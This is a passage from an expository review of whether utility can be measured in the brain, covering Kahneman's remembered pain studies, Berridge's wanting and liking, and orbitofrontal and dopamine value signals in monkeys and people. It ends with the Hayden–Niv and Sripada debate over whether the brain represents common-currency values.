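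The same thing can happen in hospitals. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what had come before, and those patients remembered the procedure as less bad than the other patients did. Taking the instrument out at once would minimise the pain patients experience, but leaving it in may make them more willing to come back for their next examination.

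All of these episodes were short, and the people in them could do little but endure them. Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may occur only in such cases. But even one clear case shows that people don't always choose what gives them the best experience.

### Wanting without liking

Choice can diverge from pleasure even when memory is accurate. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have found that different brain mechanisms produce "liking", the pleasure of a reward, and "wanting", the motivation to get it. Because rats cannot report pleasure, Berridge measures liking by their reactions to taste. Much like human babies, they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

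In work published in 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson injected rats with a toxin that destroys the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists then believed produced pleasure. In some rats, the toxin removed up to 99% of the dopamine in the affected brain regions. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food all around them if the researchers had not fed them by tube. Berridge and Robinson then dripped solutions into the rats' mouths and filmed their faces. The rats responded to sugar as positively as healthy rats did. When the researchers followed a sweet taste with a drug that causes nausea, the rats learned to react to that taste with disgust, so their expressions were not just fixed reflexes to sweetness. The rats apparently still liked sugar, even though they would do nothing to get it.

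The reverse also happens. Extra dopamine makes rats work harder for sugar without making them react to it with more pleasure. In 2013 Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of very salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it. A memory of pleasure can't explain this, because they had only ever found the water disgusting.

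Facial reactions are indirect evidence of how a rat feels, and wanting and liking may be less cleanly divided in humans. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues found that people enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine and less after taking one that blocks it. But many addicts crave a drug they no longer much enjoy, which suggests that people too can want something more than they like it. Neuroscientists usually identify value signals by how well they match choices, so a signal identified this way could reflect wanting rather than pleasure.

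### What current instruments can measure

In 2005 the best candidate for a physiological hedonimeter was the difference in electrical activity between the front left and front right of the brain. Kahneman and Riis (2005), in *Living, and thinking about it*, thought a portable device could one day use it to track people's feelings continuously. But a 2017 meta-analysis by Nikita van der Vinne and colleagues found that this difference did not distinguish depressed people from others.

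Scientists have had more success with pain. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to find a pattern of activity that rises with pain from heat. In one group of volunteers, the pattern identified at least 94% of painful stimuli and wrongly classed at most 6% of harmless warm ones as painful. It also weakened when volunteers received an opioid painkiller. When people looked at photographs of a former partner after a break-up, the pattern correctly ruled out physical pain only 73% of the time.

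These figures concern the easier task of telling pain from something else. In 2022 Xiaochun Han, Wager and colleagues tested the pattern on 295 people from eight studies. It tracked changes in one person's pain very well, with an effect size of 1.45 standard deviations, but tracked differences between people much less well, at 0.49. Readings were highly reliable only when researchers averaged at least 60 per person. A scanner can therefore give a fair idea of whether a burn hurts someone more than the last one did, but it is much worse at showing whether the burn hurts her more than it hurts her neighbour. Robbins doubted that anyone could make this comparison between people.

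In 2023, Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues described what may be the closest thing to a working hedonimeter. They implanted electrodes in the brains of four people with severe chronic pain and recorded brain activity for months while the patients lived at home. The researchers could predict each patient's pain ratings from these recordings. But they had to fit a separate model to each patient's own ratings, so the results could not show that two patients who both said "7" felt the same pain.

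Kahneman and colleagues were more hopeful about comparing people's feelings. Reported pain rises with the strength of an electric shock in a similar way for everyone, and people seem to share a recognisable neutral point. In the colonoscopy studies, an observer's running estimates of a patient's discomfort predicted the patient's later evaluation with a correlation of 0.71. This is good evidence that we can judge one another's pain, but it does not quite answer the Brahmin, who could say that his feelings follow the same curve at ten times the intensity. A better answer is that people have similar nervous systems, and he has offered no reason to think that his works differently. Doctors already rely on this assumption when they decide which patient needs more morphine.

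*(F)utility Exposed* (2022) is more pessimistic, arguing that neural measures of utility face severe conceptual and evidential problems and that even accurate ones could not directly settle questions about welfare. Pain is hard to measure this way partly because researchers check the measurements against what people say. If a measurement conflicts with a sincere report, they need some further reason to believe the measurement.

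### Whether pleasure is one quantity

The pleasure of laughing at a comedy feels different from the pleasure of understanding a proof, and it is hard to say what quality they share that could be twice as great in one as in the other. According to an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, this difficulty exists only in conscious experience, and the brain automatically compares food, music and money on a common scale of "reward". But reward, as the essay describes it, need not be conscious and helps explain addiction, so it seems closer to Berridge's wanting than to pleasure.

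A better reply is that feelings can differ in many ways and still share one dimension, as very different sounds can be equally loud. Some neural evidence supports this. In 2024 Soo Ahn Lee and colleagues scanned 58 people while they tasted either chocolate or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, and found patterns of brain activity that tracked how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was across both. But a shared dimension does not determine how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain. Kahneman and colleagues themselves compare pleasure and pain to hot and cold, two separate attributes that meet at a neutral point. How many minutes of chocolate make up for a minute of burning depends on *v*, and could differ between two people with identical readings.

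### Whether people want only experiences

The other objection, that people want more than experiences, would remain even if the hedonimeter worked perfectly. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Most people say they would not plug in. They want to write a novel, not just have the experience of writing one. The father who would die to save his child also wants something other than an experience, since he will not be alive to enjoy the result.

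People may be reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they already have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave it for a real life about which they knew nothing. Only about half wanted to leave. This weakens Nozick's argument, but a hedonist still has to explain why half would leave with no promise of feeling better.

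Kahneman and colleagues reply more modestly that they never claimed pleasure was all that mattered. Their theory applies where someone has already decided, on other grounds, that an experience should be judged by how it feels. That covers choosing between two equally effective ways of doing a colonoscopy, but not choosing whether to have a child. On this view, a perfect hedonimeter would measure one of the things a person cares about, and she would still have to decide how much it counts against the rest.

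## Value signals recorded in neurons and brain scans

Neuroscientists who look for utility in the brain usually start by inferring how much an animal values each option from its choices, not its feelings. They then look for a value signal, which is brain activity that rises or falls with those values. The as-if view gives no particular reason to expect such a signal, so finding one would tell us something new about how the animal chooses.

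### An exchange rate for juice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded neurons in monkeys choosing between two drinks in varying amounts. In one session, a monkey preferred water to an equal amount of Kool-Aid but switched when offered enough Kool-Aid. Its choices implied that it valued one drop of water as much as 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid.

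Researchers get such a number by fitting an S-shaped curve to the choices. In one common version, the probability that the monkey takes the Kool-Aid is Φ(*a* + *b* log(*k*/*w*)), where *k* and *w* are the numbers of drops of Kool-Aid and water on offer. The function Φ turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%, so the monkey is indifferent when *k*/*w* equals *e* to the power −*a*/*b*. This ratio is the exchange rate.

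The number *b* is the steepness of the curve, which measures how consistently the monkey chooses. With an exchange rate of 4.1 and a steepness of 3, a monkey would take six drops of Kool-Aid over one of water 87% of the time, and three drops over one of water 17% of the time. With the same exchange rate but a steepness of 1.5, the figures would be 72% and 32%, so the monkey would more often take the offer it values less.

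Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe above the eyes. Of these, 505 (54%) responded to the task, and most of the responses fitted one of three types. Offer value cells signal the value of one of the two drinks, whether or not the monkey chooses it. Chosen value cells signal the value of whichever drink the monkey chooses. Chosen juice cells signal which drink the monkey chooses, regardless of the amount. The table shows what each type would signal for four possible offers, with values in drops of water.

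| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value of water | Offer value of Kool-Aid | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 water or 1 Kool-Aid | water | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 1 water or 3 Kool-Aid | water | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 water or 6 Kool-Aid | Kool-Aid | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 water or 10 Kool-Aid | Kool-Aid | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The first and last rows distinguish neurons that track value from neurons that track quantity. A neuron that tracked the amount of liquid would respond more strongly in the last row, where the monkey gets ten drops, than in the first, where it gets three, whereas a chosen value cell would respond more strongly in the first. Some cells fire less as value rises. *Integration of Multiple Determinants in the Neuronal Computation of Economic Values* (Raghuraman and Padoa-Schioppa, 2014) describes chosen value cells as combining the type and amount of juice in a way that reflects the animal's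 own valuation.

The researchers also tested whether other quantities, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between their values, described the neurons' activity better. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011), a review, reports that the original three quantities did significantly better than any of these. Fewer than 5% of the neurons responded to where an offer appeared on the screen or which way the monkey moved its eyes, so the values seem to belong to the drinks and not to the movements that obtain them. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019), from another laboratory, did find many neurons that followed the difference in value. Monkeys in that study saw two options one after the other, and the neurons followed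 the difference once the second appeared. The two laboratories used different tasks, and both found signals that depend on value.

Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, had monkeys choose between bundles of two juices, much as Samuelson's shopper chose between baskets of two goods. They used the choices to draw indifference curves, each of which joins bundles that an animal likes equally. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes a neuron that responded similarly to two bundles on the same curve, although they contained different amounts of each juice. It responded more strongly to a bundle the monkey preferred, even when that bundle contained less of one juice. In related recordings, monkeys that had drunk a lot of one juice came to value it less than the other, and the neurons'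 responses changed to match.

### The same juice against different alternatives

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, offered monkeys three juices in pairs, mixing the pairs together within a session. The neurons typically responded to a juice in the same way whichever juice was the alternative, which the researchers call menu invariance. If the response had depended on the alternative, it would be hard to call it the value of the juice.

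Choices that follow menu-invariant values must be transitive, as Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out. A monkey that chooses apple over grape, grape over water and water over apple can't be comparing fixed values. Menu invariance might explain why people and animals usually choose transitively. But experimenters can devise options among which people choose intransitively, and the review leaves open whether the neurons would still be menu-invariant in those cases.

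Bernheim's computer, which stores the winner of every pair of options but no utilities, would choose between the three juices as consistently as the monkeys did. But nothing in its code would represent apple juice the same way when the alternative was grape juice as when it was water. The monkeys' neurons do contain such a representation. This is evidence that the monkeys were not choosing as the computer does, at least if they used these signals to choose.

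In *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016) found that when the juices changed, the neurons switched to representing the new ones, while the groupings within the circuit persisted. This helps explain how a limited number of neurons could handle an unlimited variety of goods.

### Neurons that rescale

A person may choose between ice creams in the morning and between cars in the afternoon. A neuron's firing rate is limited, so if it represented both on one fixed scale, all ice creams would produce nearly the same rate. In 2009 Padoa-Schioppa found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex show range adaptation, which means they use roughly the same range of firing rates for whatever range of values is on offer. If the largest offer doubles, each extra drop of juice adds about half as much firing as before.

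*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the puzzle this creates. Suppose offers of juice A range from 0 to 2 drops and offers of juice B from 0 to 5. One drop of A is halfway up its range, so it produces the same firing as 2.5 drops of B. If offers of B now go up to 10 drops, the halfway point is 5 drops. A monkey that simply compared firing rates would then treat one drop of A as worth 5 drops of B instead of 2.5, just because larger offers of B had become available.

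Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions by doubling or halving the range of one juice partway through. If the monkeys had compared raw firing rates, the exchange rates between the juices before and after the change should have differed by a factor of about two. On average, their ratio was 1.006. Something later in the decision process must correct for the change, perhaps by giving each spike (a single electrical pulse from a neuron) more weight when the range is wide.

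Adaptation helps neurons distinguish similar offers, even though the brain then has to undo its effect. Firing rates vary randomly from one moment to the next, so neurons that use only a small part of their range represent similar offers by rates that are hard to tell apart. Rustichini and colleagues prove that, for neurons with straight-line responses, full adaptation maximises the average value of what the animal chooses. The 447 offer value responses they analysed followed roughly straight lines on average.

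Adaptation is not always complete, as the title of *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) indicates. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* found evidence of adaptation in people, throughout the network of brain regions that tracked value. Participants chose between a fixed payment now and various later payments, whose values covered either a narrow or a wide range. Reading a value from one of these signals therefore requires knowing which options the person has recently been considering. Within a single range, a linear signal can still preserve the ratios between differences in value that cardinal utility requires.

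### Utility from gambles and the response of dopamine neurons

The juice experiments do not by themselves establish cardinal utility. When researchers express the value of Kool-Aid in drops of water, they assume that six drops are worth twice as much as three. A monkey that values each extra drop less than the last could make the same choices. To find out how much each extra drop matters, researchers have to offer the monkey gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did in theory.

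Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured the utility of different amounts of blackcurrant juice for two monkeys. They set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, then offered a 50% chance of each and looked for the guaranteed amount that a monkey liked as much as the gamble. For one monkey on one day, this was 0.76 ml, which therefore had a utility of 0.5. The 0.66 ml between 0.1 and 0.76 added only as much utility as the 0.44 ml between 0.76 and 1.2. The researchers then used 0.76 ml as a prize in two new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and continued until they had enough points to draw a curve.

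Both monkeys' utility curves were S-shaped. Extra juice added little utility when the amount was small, more when it was middling, and less again when it was large. The curves were also tested on 12 gambles that had not been used to fit them. They predicted how much guaranteed juice the monkeys would accept in place of each gamble better than the gambles' average payouts did. These monkeys' choices therefore reflected something close to a cardinal utility function for juice, over a range of about a millilitre.

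The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Many neuroscientists think these neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it predicted. The neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, a 2017 review, reports that they respond more strongly to bigger and more probable rewards and more weakly to delayed ones. It was not known whether the neurons signal these errors in millilitres or in utility.

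Each monkey saw one of three signs, which promised a 50–50 gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 ml, 0.5 and 0.8 ml, or 0.9 and 1.2 ml. The larger prize was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, so winning it gave the same prediction error in millilitres, but the error in utility was largest for the middle gamble, where the monkeys' utility curves were steepest. The neurons responded about twice as strongly to winning 0.8 ml as to winning 0.4 or 1.2 ml. Their responses followed the slope of the curve, which is the marginal utility of juice, or the utility that a little more of it adds.

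In a further test, 37 other neurons responded to unexpected squirts of juice in up to 12 sizes. The average response closely followed each monkey's utility curve, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97. Stauffer and colleagues note that nothing in economics required this match. Economists use diminishing marginal utility to explain why people avoid risk, but only as an "as-if" concept, since they observe only choices. Here it matched how the monkeys' neurons responded to juice they received without making a choice.

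A signal of this kind could teach an animal the expected utility of a gamble. In the simplest learning rule, the animal keeps a prediction *V* and after each reward changes it to *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*), where *r* is the reward's value and *α* is a small fraction. Over many trials *V* settles near the average of *r*, which is the average amount of juice if *r* is measured in millilitres and the expected utility if *r* is measured in utility.

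Stauffer and colleagues trained a more elaborate version of this model on the recorded dopamine responses. The trained model assigned a higher value to a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml than to one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml, although both yield 0.65 ml on average. The monkeys also valued the riskier gamble more, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the cue for it.

When a monkey received the smaller prize, however, the neurons' responses as a group did not significantly follow marginal utility, possibly because dopamine neurons already fire slowly and have little room to fire less. The main gambles also gave every prize a 50% probability, so they could not show whether monkeys weigh other probabilities as expected utility requires. Allais's choices suggest that people do not weigh probabilities that way.

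Schultz's laboratory at Cambridge took up the second problem by testing the continuity axiom. For three options that a monkey had ranked, the researchers looked for a gamble on the best and the worst that it liked as much as the middle one, like the 60% gamble that matched the lake. The monkeys' choices satisfied the axiom. In 2023 Simone Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz compared these points of indifference with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. Individual neurons differed widely in how they responded to the size and probability of a reward, but a signal combined from many neurons matched the monkeys' values well. A single electrode may therefore miss a utility signal that the population carries. However, the same laboratory has found that monkeys, like people, violate independence, the axiom that Allais's choices break.

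In 2025 Margarida Sousa and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how strongly they respond to different amounts of reward and in how much they discount delayed rewards. By combining less than half a second of activity from many neurons, the researchers could reconstruct a map of how much reward might come and when. Together, these neurons carry more information than an expected utility, which is a single average.

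### A common currency in the human brain

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in healthy people's brains, so most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI. In 2007 Hilke Plassmann and colleagues scanned hungry volunteers while they bid for snacks. After each bid, a price was drawn at random, and the volunteer bought the snack at that price if her bid was at least as high. She had no reason to bid less than the snack was worth to her, since a lower bid could lose her the snack but couldn't reduce the price. Activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex rose with the bids. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, a review that discusses this work, stresses that "subjective value" here refers to what someone chooses and not to how pleasant she consciously finds it, so the activity tracked what Kahneman calls decision utility.

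The same year, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested whether these signals reflect differences between people. Their volunteers chose between $20 now and larger sums later. Many people's choices fit the rule *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *V* is the value today, *A* the sum, *D* the delay in days and *k* the person's impatience. For example, $40 in 100 days is worth 40/2 = $20 today to someone with a *k* of 0.01, but only 40/5 = $8 to a more impatient person with a *k* of 0.04. In several brain regions, activity followed the values calculated from each volunteer's own choices, so it fell more steeply with delay in more impatient volunteers. A signal that followed only the sum or the delay would not have differed between volunteers in this way.

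Comparing snacks with money seems to require a single scale. The common-currency hypothesis is that the brain represents the values of different goods on such a scale. In 2011 Dino Levy and Glimcher tested this by having people who had gone without food and water choose between gambles for money, food or water. Activity in one brain region mainly tracked the value of food, and activity in another mainly tracked the value of money. But in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, activity tracked both on a scale that could have guided choices between them. In a 2012 review, they combined 13 imaging studies and found that activity in the same small area tracked value across many kinds of reward.

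Value signals appear in many kinds of choices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list studies in which people weighed money against food, risk or delay, or the number of electric shocks against their probability. In one, people made hypothetical moral choices that traded the number of lives at risk against the chance of a successful rescue. In all these studies, activity in the central or medial orbitofrontal cortex followed the values implied by people's choices. Monkeys will also give up some juice to look at pictures of other monkeys, and their orbitofrontal neurons follow the combined value of the juice and the picture.

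In 2013, Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Kable carried out the largest check on these findings by combining the results of 206 imaging studies. Some regions responded strongly to both gains and losses, which suggests they track how important or exciting an outcome is rather than how good it is. But activity rose with value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and in part of the ventral striatum, a deep region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. This held for money and for rewards such as food, both when people were deciding and when they received the reward.

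Overlap between scans does not prove that the same neurons respond to money and to food. The smallest area a scanner can distinguish contains many neurons, so it could hold two separate groups. Value signals also tend to appear nearer the middle of the brain in the scans than in recordings from monkeys, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai could not fully explain why. People and monkeys may differ in anatomy, and scanners pick up a poor signal from the central orbitofrontal cortex.

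Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by recording from people with epilepsy who have electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. In 2011 Rick Jenison and colleagues found 16 neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and learning, that responded in proportion to the value patients placed on foods they could buy. In 2020 Alizée Lopez-Persem and colleagues analysed recordings from 36 patients, made with electrodes that pick up the activity of many neurons at once. Activity in both the ventromedial prefrontal and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex rose with how much patients said they liked various kinds of items. The signal appeared even during a task unrelated to how much they liked the items, which is hard to explain if people construct their preferences only when asked about them.

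### Changing values with an electric current

All this evidence is compatible with a brain that represents values in one place and makes its choices in another. Bernheim imagined a similar program, which calculates expected payoffs but has another routine that overrides them. To rule this out, researchers have to change the signal and see whether choices change with it.

Injuries provide some evidence. A monkey that has eaten its fill of one food will normally choose another, but monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex are much less likely to switch. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to the amygdala also has this effect, but damage to most other tested regions does not. They also describe a study by Nathalie Camille and colleagues, in which people with orbitofrontal damage chose between combinations of foods. These patients made circular choices, such as A over B,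 B over C, and C over A, significantly more often than other people, as we would expect if they had lost part of what normally keeps values consistent.

In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found that temporarily switching the region off made the exchange rate between two juices change erratically and the animals' choices more variable. Mice also had groups of neurons like those in monkeys, but in mice the signals depended on where an offer was.

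Studies of injury and inactivation show that the region is needed, but not that more activity there means more value. In experiments published in 2020, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory tried to raise the value monkeys placed on juices by electrically stimulating their orbitofrontal cortex. The cells for the two juices are mixed together, so an electrode can't excite one group alone. The researchers used range adaptation to work around this.

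Suppose that, on a common scale, offers of juice A are worth up to 4 units and offers of juice B up to 10, and that the cells for each juice fire between 0 and 20 extra spikes per second. Each extra spike per second then represents 0.2 units of A but 0.5 units of B. A current that adds two spikes per second to every cell should raise the value of A by 0.4 and that of B by 1, so the monkey should choose B more often. If A has the wider range, the same current should favour A.

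The monkeys' choices followed this prediction. When both juices were on the screen, a current of 50 microamperes shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range. In a second experiment, where the juices appeared one after the other, low currents again biased choices in ways that suggested higher values, while a current of 125 microamperes during the second offer made choices more variable. These results are hard to explain if the neurons merely register a decision made elsewhere. The monkeys acted as though the juices had become more valuable, by amounts that depended on how the neurons had scaled them.

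The increase in variability was harder to interpret, because a strong current can spread to nearby fibres that connect other regions. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, therefore used currents of only 5 to 15 microamperes. In 42 sessions they applied the current during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two offers. The exchange rate between the juices stayed about the same, but the curve became less steep, as when the steepness fell from 3 to 1.5 in the earlier example. In 49 sessions with the current during the first offer, the steepness did not change.

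The current did not make these monkeys slower or more likely to fail to complete a trial, which suggests that distraction was not why they chose less consistently. They also did not fall back on habits such as always choosing the same side. The weak current most likely disrupted the comparison of the values without changing the values themselves. This is good evidence that part of the comparison takes place in the orbitofrontal cortex, but it comes from two monkeys with a lot of practice at choosing between juices. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment on a person choosing a job or a house.

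### Glimcher's claim

Glimcher has drawn the boldest conclusion from this research, that people choose as they do because their brains represent subjective values and select the option with the highest one. Glimcher, Dorris and Bayer (2005) named the idea in *Physiological utility theory and the neuroeconomics of choice*, and Glimcher developed it in his 2011 book, *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*. He calls this the "hard" version of expected utility theory and the as-if version "soft".

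On Glimcher's view, a subjective value is the average firing rate of a particular group of neurons, in spikes per second. It can't be negative, and it can't be much above 1,000 because neurons can't fire faster than that. Zero means no firing, and the brain measures better and worse relative to the neurons' baseline rate. Subjective values would therefore have a natural zero and unit, whereas those of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are set by convention. They would also differ from those utilities wherever people's choices violate the axioms, because Glimcher wants a theory of the choices people actually make. Because firing is partly random, people will sometimes choose the option with the lower subjective value.

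Unlike the soft theory, the hard one could be wrong about the brain even if it predicted every choice correctly. The evidence for it so far is strongest in monkeys choosing between juices, where researchers have found the signals, matched them to choices, and shifted the choices by changing the signals. In people, there is strong evidence that the same kind of signal exists, but the evidence that it causes choices comes mainly from patients with brain injuries. Glimcher's units also need careful interpretation, because a firing rate is a definite physical quantity but the value it represents depends on what else the animal has been offered. After range adaptation, 20 spikes per second may stand for two drops of juice in one session and four in the next.

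## Whether the brain's value signals amount to a utility function

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv question whether the brain represents values at all in most choices. They define an option's value as a single number for how much it is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good, regardless of what else is on offer. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they need to, but doubt that people usually choose this way.

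Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends the common-currency hypothesis against Hayden and Niv. His value scale has to represent how much better one option is than another, and options must be chosen or rejected because of where they fall on it. A utility function must also assign its numbers to outcomes, keep those numbers the same from one choice to the next, and average them weighted by probability. A reply to Hayden and Niv could therefore support the value scale without showing that the brain has a utility function.

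### What else the neurons might signal

An animal that expects a large reward pays more attention, becomes more aroused and moves more vigorously. A neuron that responds to any of these changes will fire more for better options, even if it doesn't encode value. Hayden and Niv think this problem is built into the method, because researchers infer values from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value.

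Neurons might also signal which reward is coming rather than how good it is. Suppose each neuron responds to three juices in an order unrelated to their value. There are six possible orders, so about a sixth of the neurons would fire most for the best juice and least for the worst, and another sixth would do the reverse. Both groups would look like value signals. Hayden and Niv point out that some orbitofrontal neurons do fire more as value rises, some fire less, and most show no relation to value. They also cite a 2013 study by Miriam Klein-Flügge and colleagues that measured reward identity and value separately and found that orbitofrontal activity followed identity.

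Better experiments can rule out some of these explanations. For example, thirsty mice lick more when they expect a reward, so a neuron that controls licking could look like a value neuron. *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex* used six smells that predicted reward with various probabilities, separated responses to the smells from responses to licking, and still found value signals across much of the frontal cortex. In the juice experiments, chosen value cells responded to the amount of juice as well as its type, which a neuron that only identified the juice would not do. Attention also doesn't easily explain why an electric current biased choices toward whichever juice had the wider range of amounts. The objection is strong against studies that use a few options and only record activity, but much weaker against these experiments.

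### Values that depend on the alternatives

In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found orbitofrontal neurons whose response to a reward depended on the other reward available. If a monkey liked A best and C least, a neuron might respond weakly to B when the alternative was A but strongly when the alternative was C. Hayden and Niv argue that such a neuron signals a preference between two options, not the value of either. A signal that tracks the difference in value between two options results from comparing them, so it can't be an input to that comparison.

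In some experiments, it is impossible to determine whether a neuron signals an option's value or the difference in value between two options. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that researchers use "subjective value" for the worth of an outcome, the worth of a gamble on several outcomes, and the difference in worth between two options. If a gamble worth 3 competes with an option worth 0, the gamble's value and the difference are both 3. If the alternative is worth 2, the gamble's value is still 3 but the difference is 1. Only experiments in which the two numbers differ can show which one a neuron signals.

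Hayden and Niv conclude that nobody can read an option's own value from a code that depends on the alternatives. That holds for the neurons Tremblay and Schultz recorded, but not for the whole region. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that most neurons there respond to an option's value in the same way whatever the alternative is. These neurons do adapt to the range of values on offer, but a researcher who knows the range can correct for it.

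### The relativity problem

Suppose researchers found neurons whose firing perfectly matched the values inferred from someone's choices. To show that the neurons signalled value and not just preference, they would need a case where the two differed. Tom Schonberg and colleagues can produce what seems to be such a case by training people to press a button when a tone accompanies a picture of a certain snack. People later choose that snack more often, although the snack itself hasn't improved. If the neurons follow the new choices, they seem to signal preference, but if they don't, researchers still need some other reason to think that they signal value.

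Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", by analogy with Einstein's point that there is no external frame of reference for measuring motion. No experiment can distinguish value from preference if the two never differ, and if they can differ, it is unclear how to define value. They add that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change after training of this kind.

How much this matters depends on what the brain measurement is for. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, utility represents preference, so a signal that measures utility should change whenever preference does. After the training, the snack has a higher utility for that person. Sripada could say the same, since he defines value by its role in decisions. The problem is serious for anyone who hopes to use brain signals to correct a person's choices, because they would need a reason to trust the signal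 over the choice, and a good match with earlier choices does not provide one.

### The additivity test

Hayden and Niv suggest an experiment that would persuade them more than another correlation. A monkey learns that one picture means 0.05 ml of juice and another means 0.10 ml. The researchers then show it two 0.05 ml offers together for the first time. If its neurons signal value on a common scale, they should respond to the pair much as they do to the single 0.10 ml offer. Neurons that merely identify pictures would not be expected to respond this way. Hayden and Niv would find the result more convincing still if the response stayed the same after training had changed the monkey's preferences without changing the juice's worth.

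In 2021 they knew of nobody who had run this test, and the evidence Sripada assembled five years later does not include it. The recordings with bundles of two juices come fairly close, because neurons responded similarly to different bundles that a monkey liked equally. But those experiments did not test whether a new combination of small offers produces the same response as one large offer.

Passing the test would show less than its name suggests. Two offers of 0.05 ml contain the same amount of juice as one offer of 0.10 ml, so they should have the same value on any scale, even one that only ranks amounts. A neuron that tracked the total volume of juice would also pass. The result would not show that 0.10 ml is worth twice as much as 0.05 ml, and for an animal with a curved utility function it generally isn't. Evidence for cardinal utility has to come from comparing how much a signal changes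 between amounts with how much utility changes, as measured from choices involving gambles. Stauffer and colleagues made this comparison with dopamine neurons.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv's main alternative to value is a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from rewards, some algorithms estimate the value of each action and then choose the best, while others adjust a policy directly.

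One of these, the actor-critic algorithm, has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward is coming, given how the animal usually behaves. The actor stores a weight for each action, and the animal is more likely to take actions with larger weights. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If the animal starts by taking all four equally often, the critic's prediction settles at (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 drops. The third action then yields 0.75 drops more than predicted, so its weight goes up, while the second yields 0.25 less, so its weight goes down. As the animal shifts towards the better actions, the prediction rises towards 3 and the prediction errors shrink. The last two actions are equally good, but one of them will get ahead by luck and eventually replace the other, so the weights may end at 0, 0, 1 and 0.

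An animal with these weights behaves perfectly, but the weights do not show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is twice as good as the first. If the third action stopped working, they would not indicate which action to try next. Partway through learning, the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. These correlate with the number of drops at about 0.67, so researchers who found neurons whose activity matched them could easily report a value signal.

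Hayden and Niv cite evidence that people sometimes learn this way. In a 2011 experiment by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw, people chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Their choices and brain activity suggested that they raised their estimate of one option while lowering that of the other, as someone would when learning which to pick. In 2015 Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options won money more often, and separately which of two others lost money less often. When the researchers later paired the worse winning option with the better losing one, people tended to choose the losing one, which had been the right choice in its original pair. Palminteri and colleagues described this as value that depends on context, whereas Hayden and Niv see it as a policy. On either reading, these people were not using a fixed scale that ranks a chance of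 winning money above a chance of losing it.

Sripada replies that algorithms like the actor-critic do use value, but only while they are learning. The errors of 0.75 and −0.25 are amounts on a single scale, and an animal that learns this way from food, safety and company must put all three on a common scale somewhere. This argument is convincing. He also argues that an optimal policy conveys information about value, because it shows which actions maximise it. This adds little, since Bernheim's computer can also identify the best option without representing how much better it is.

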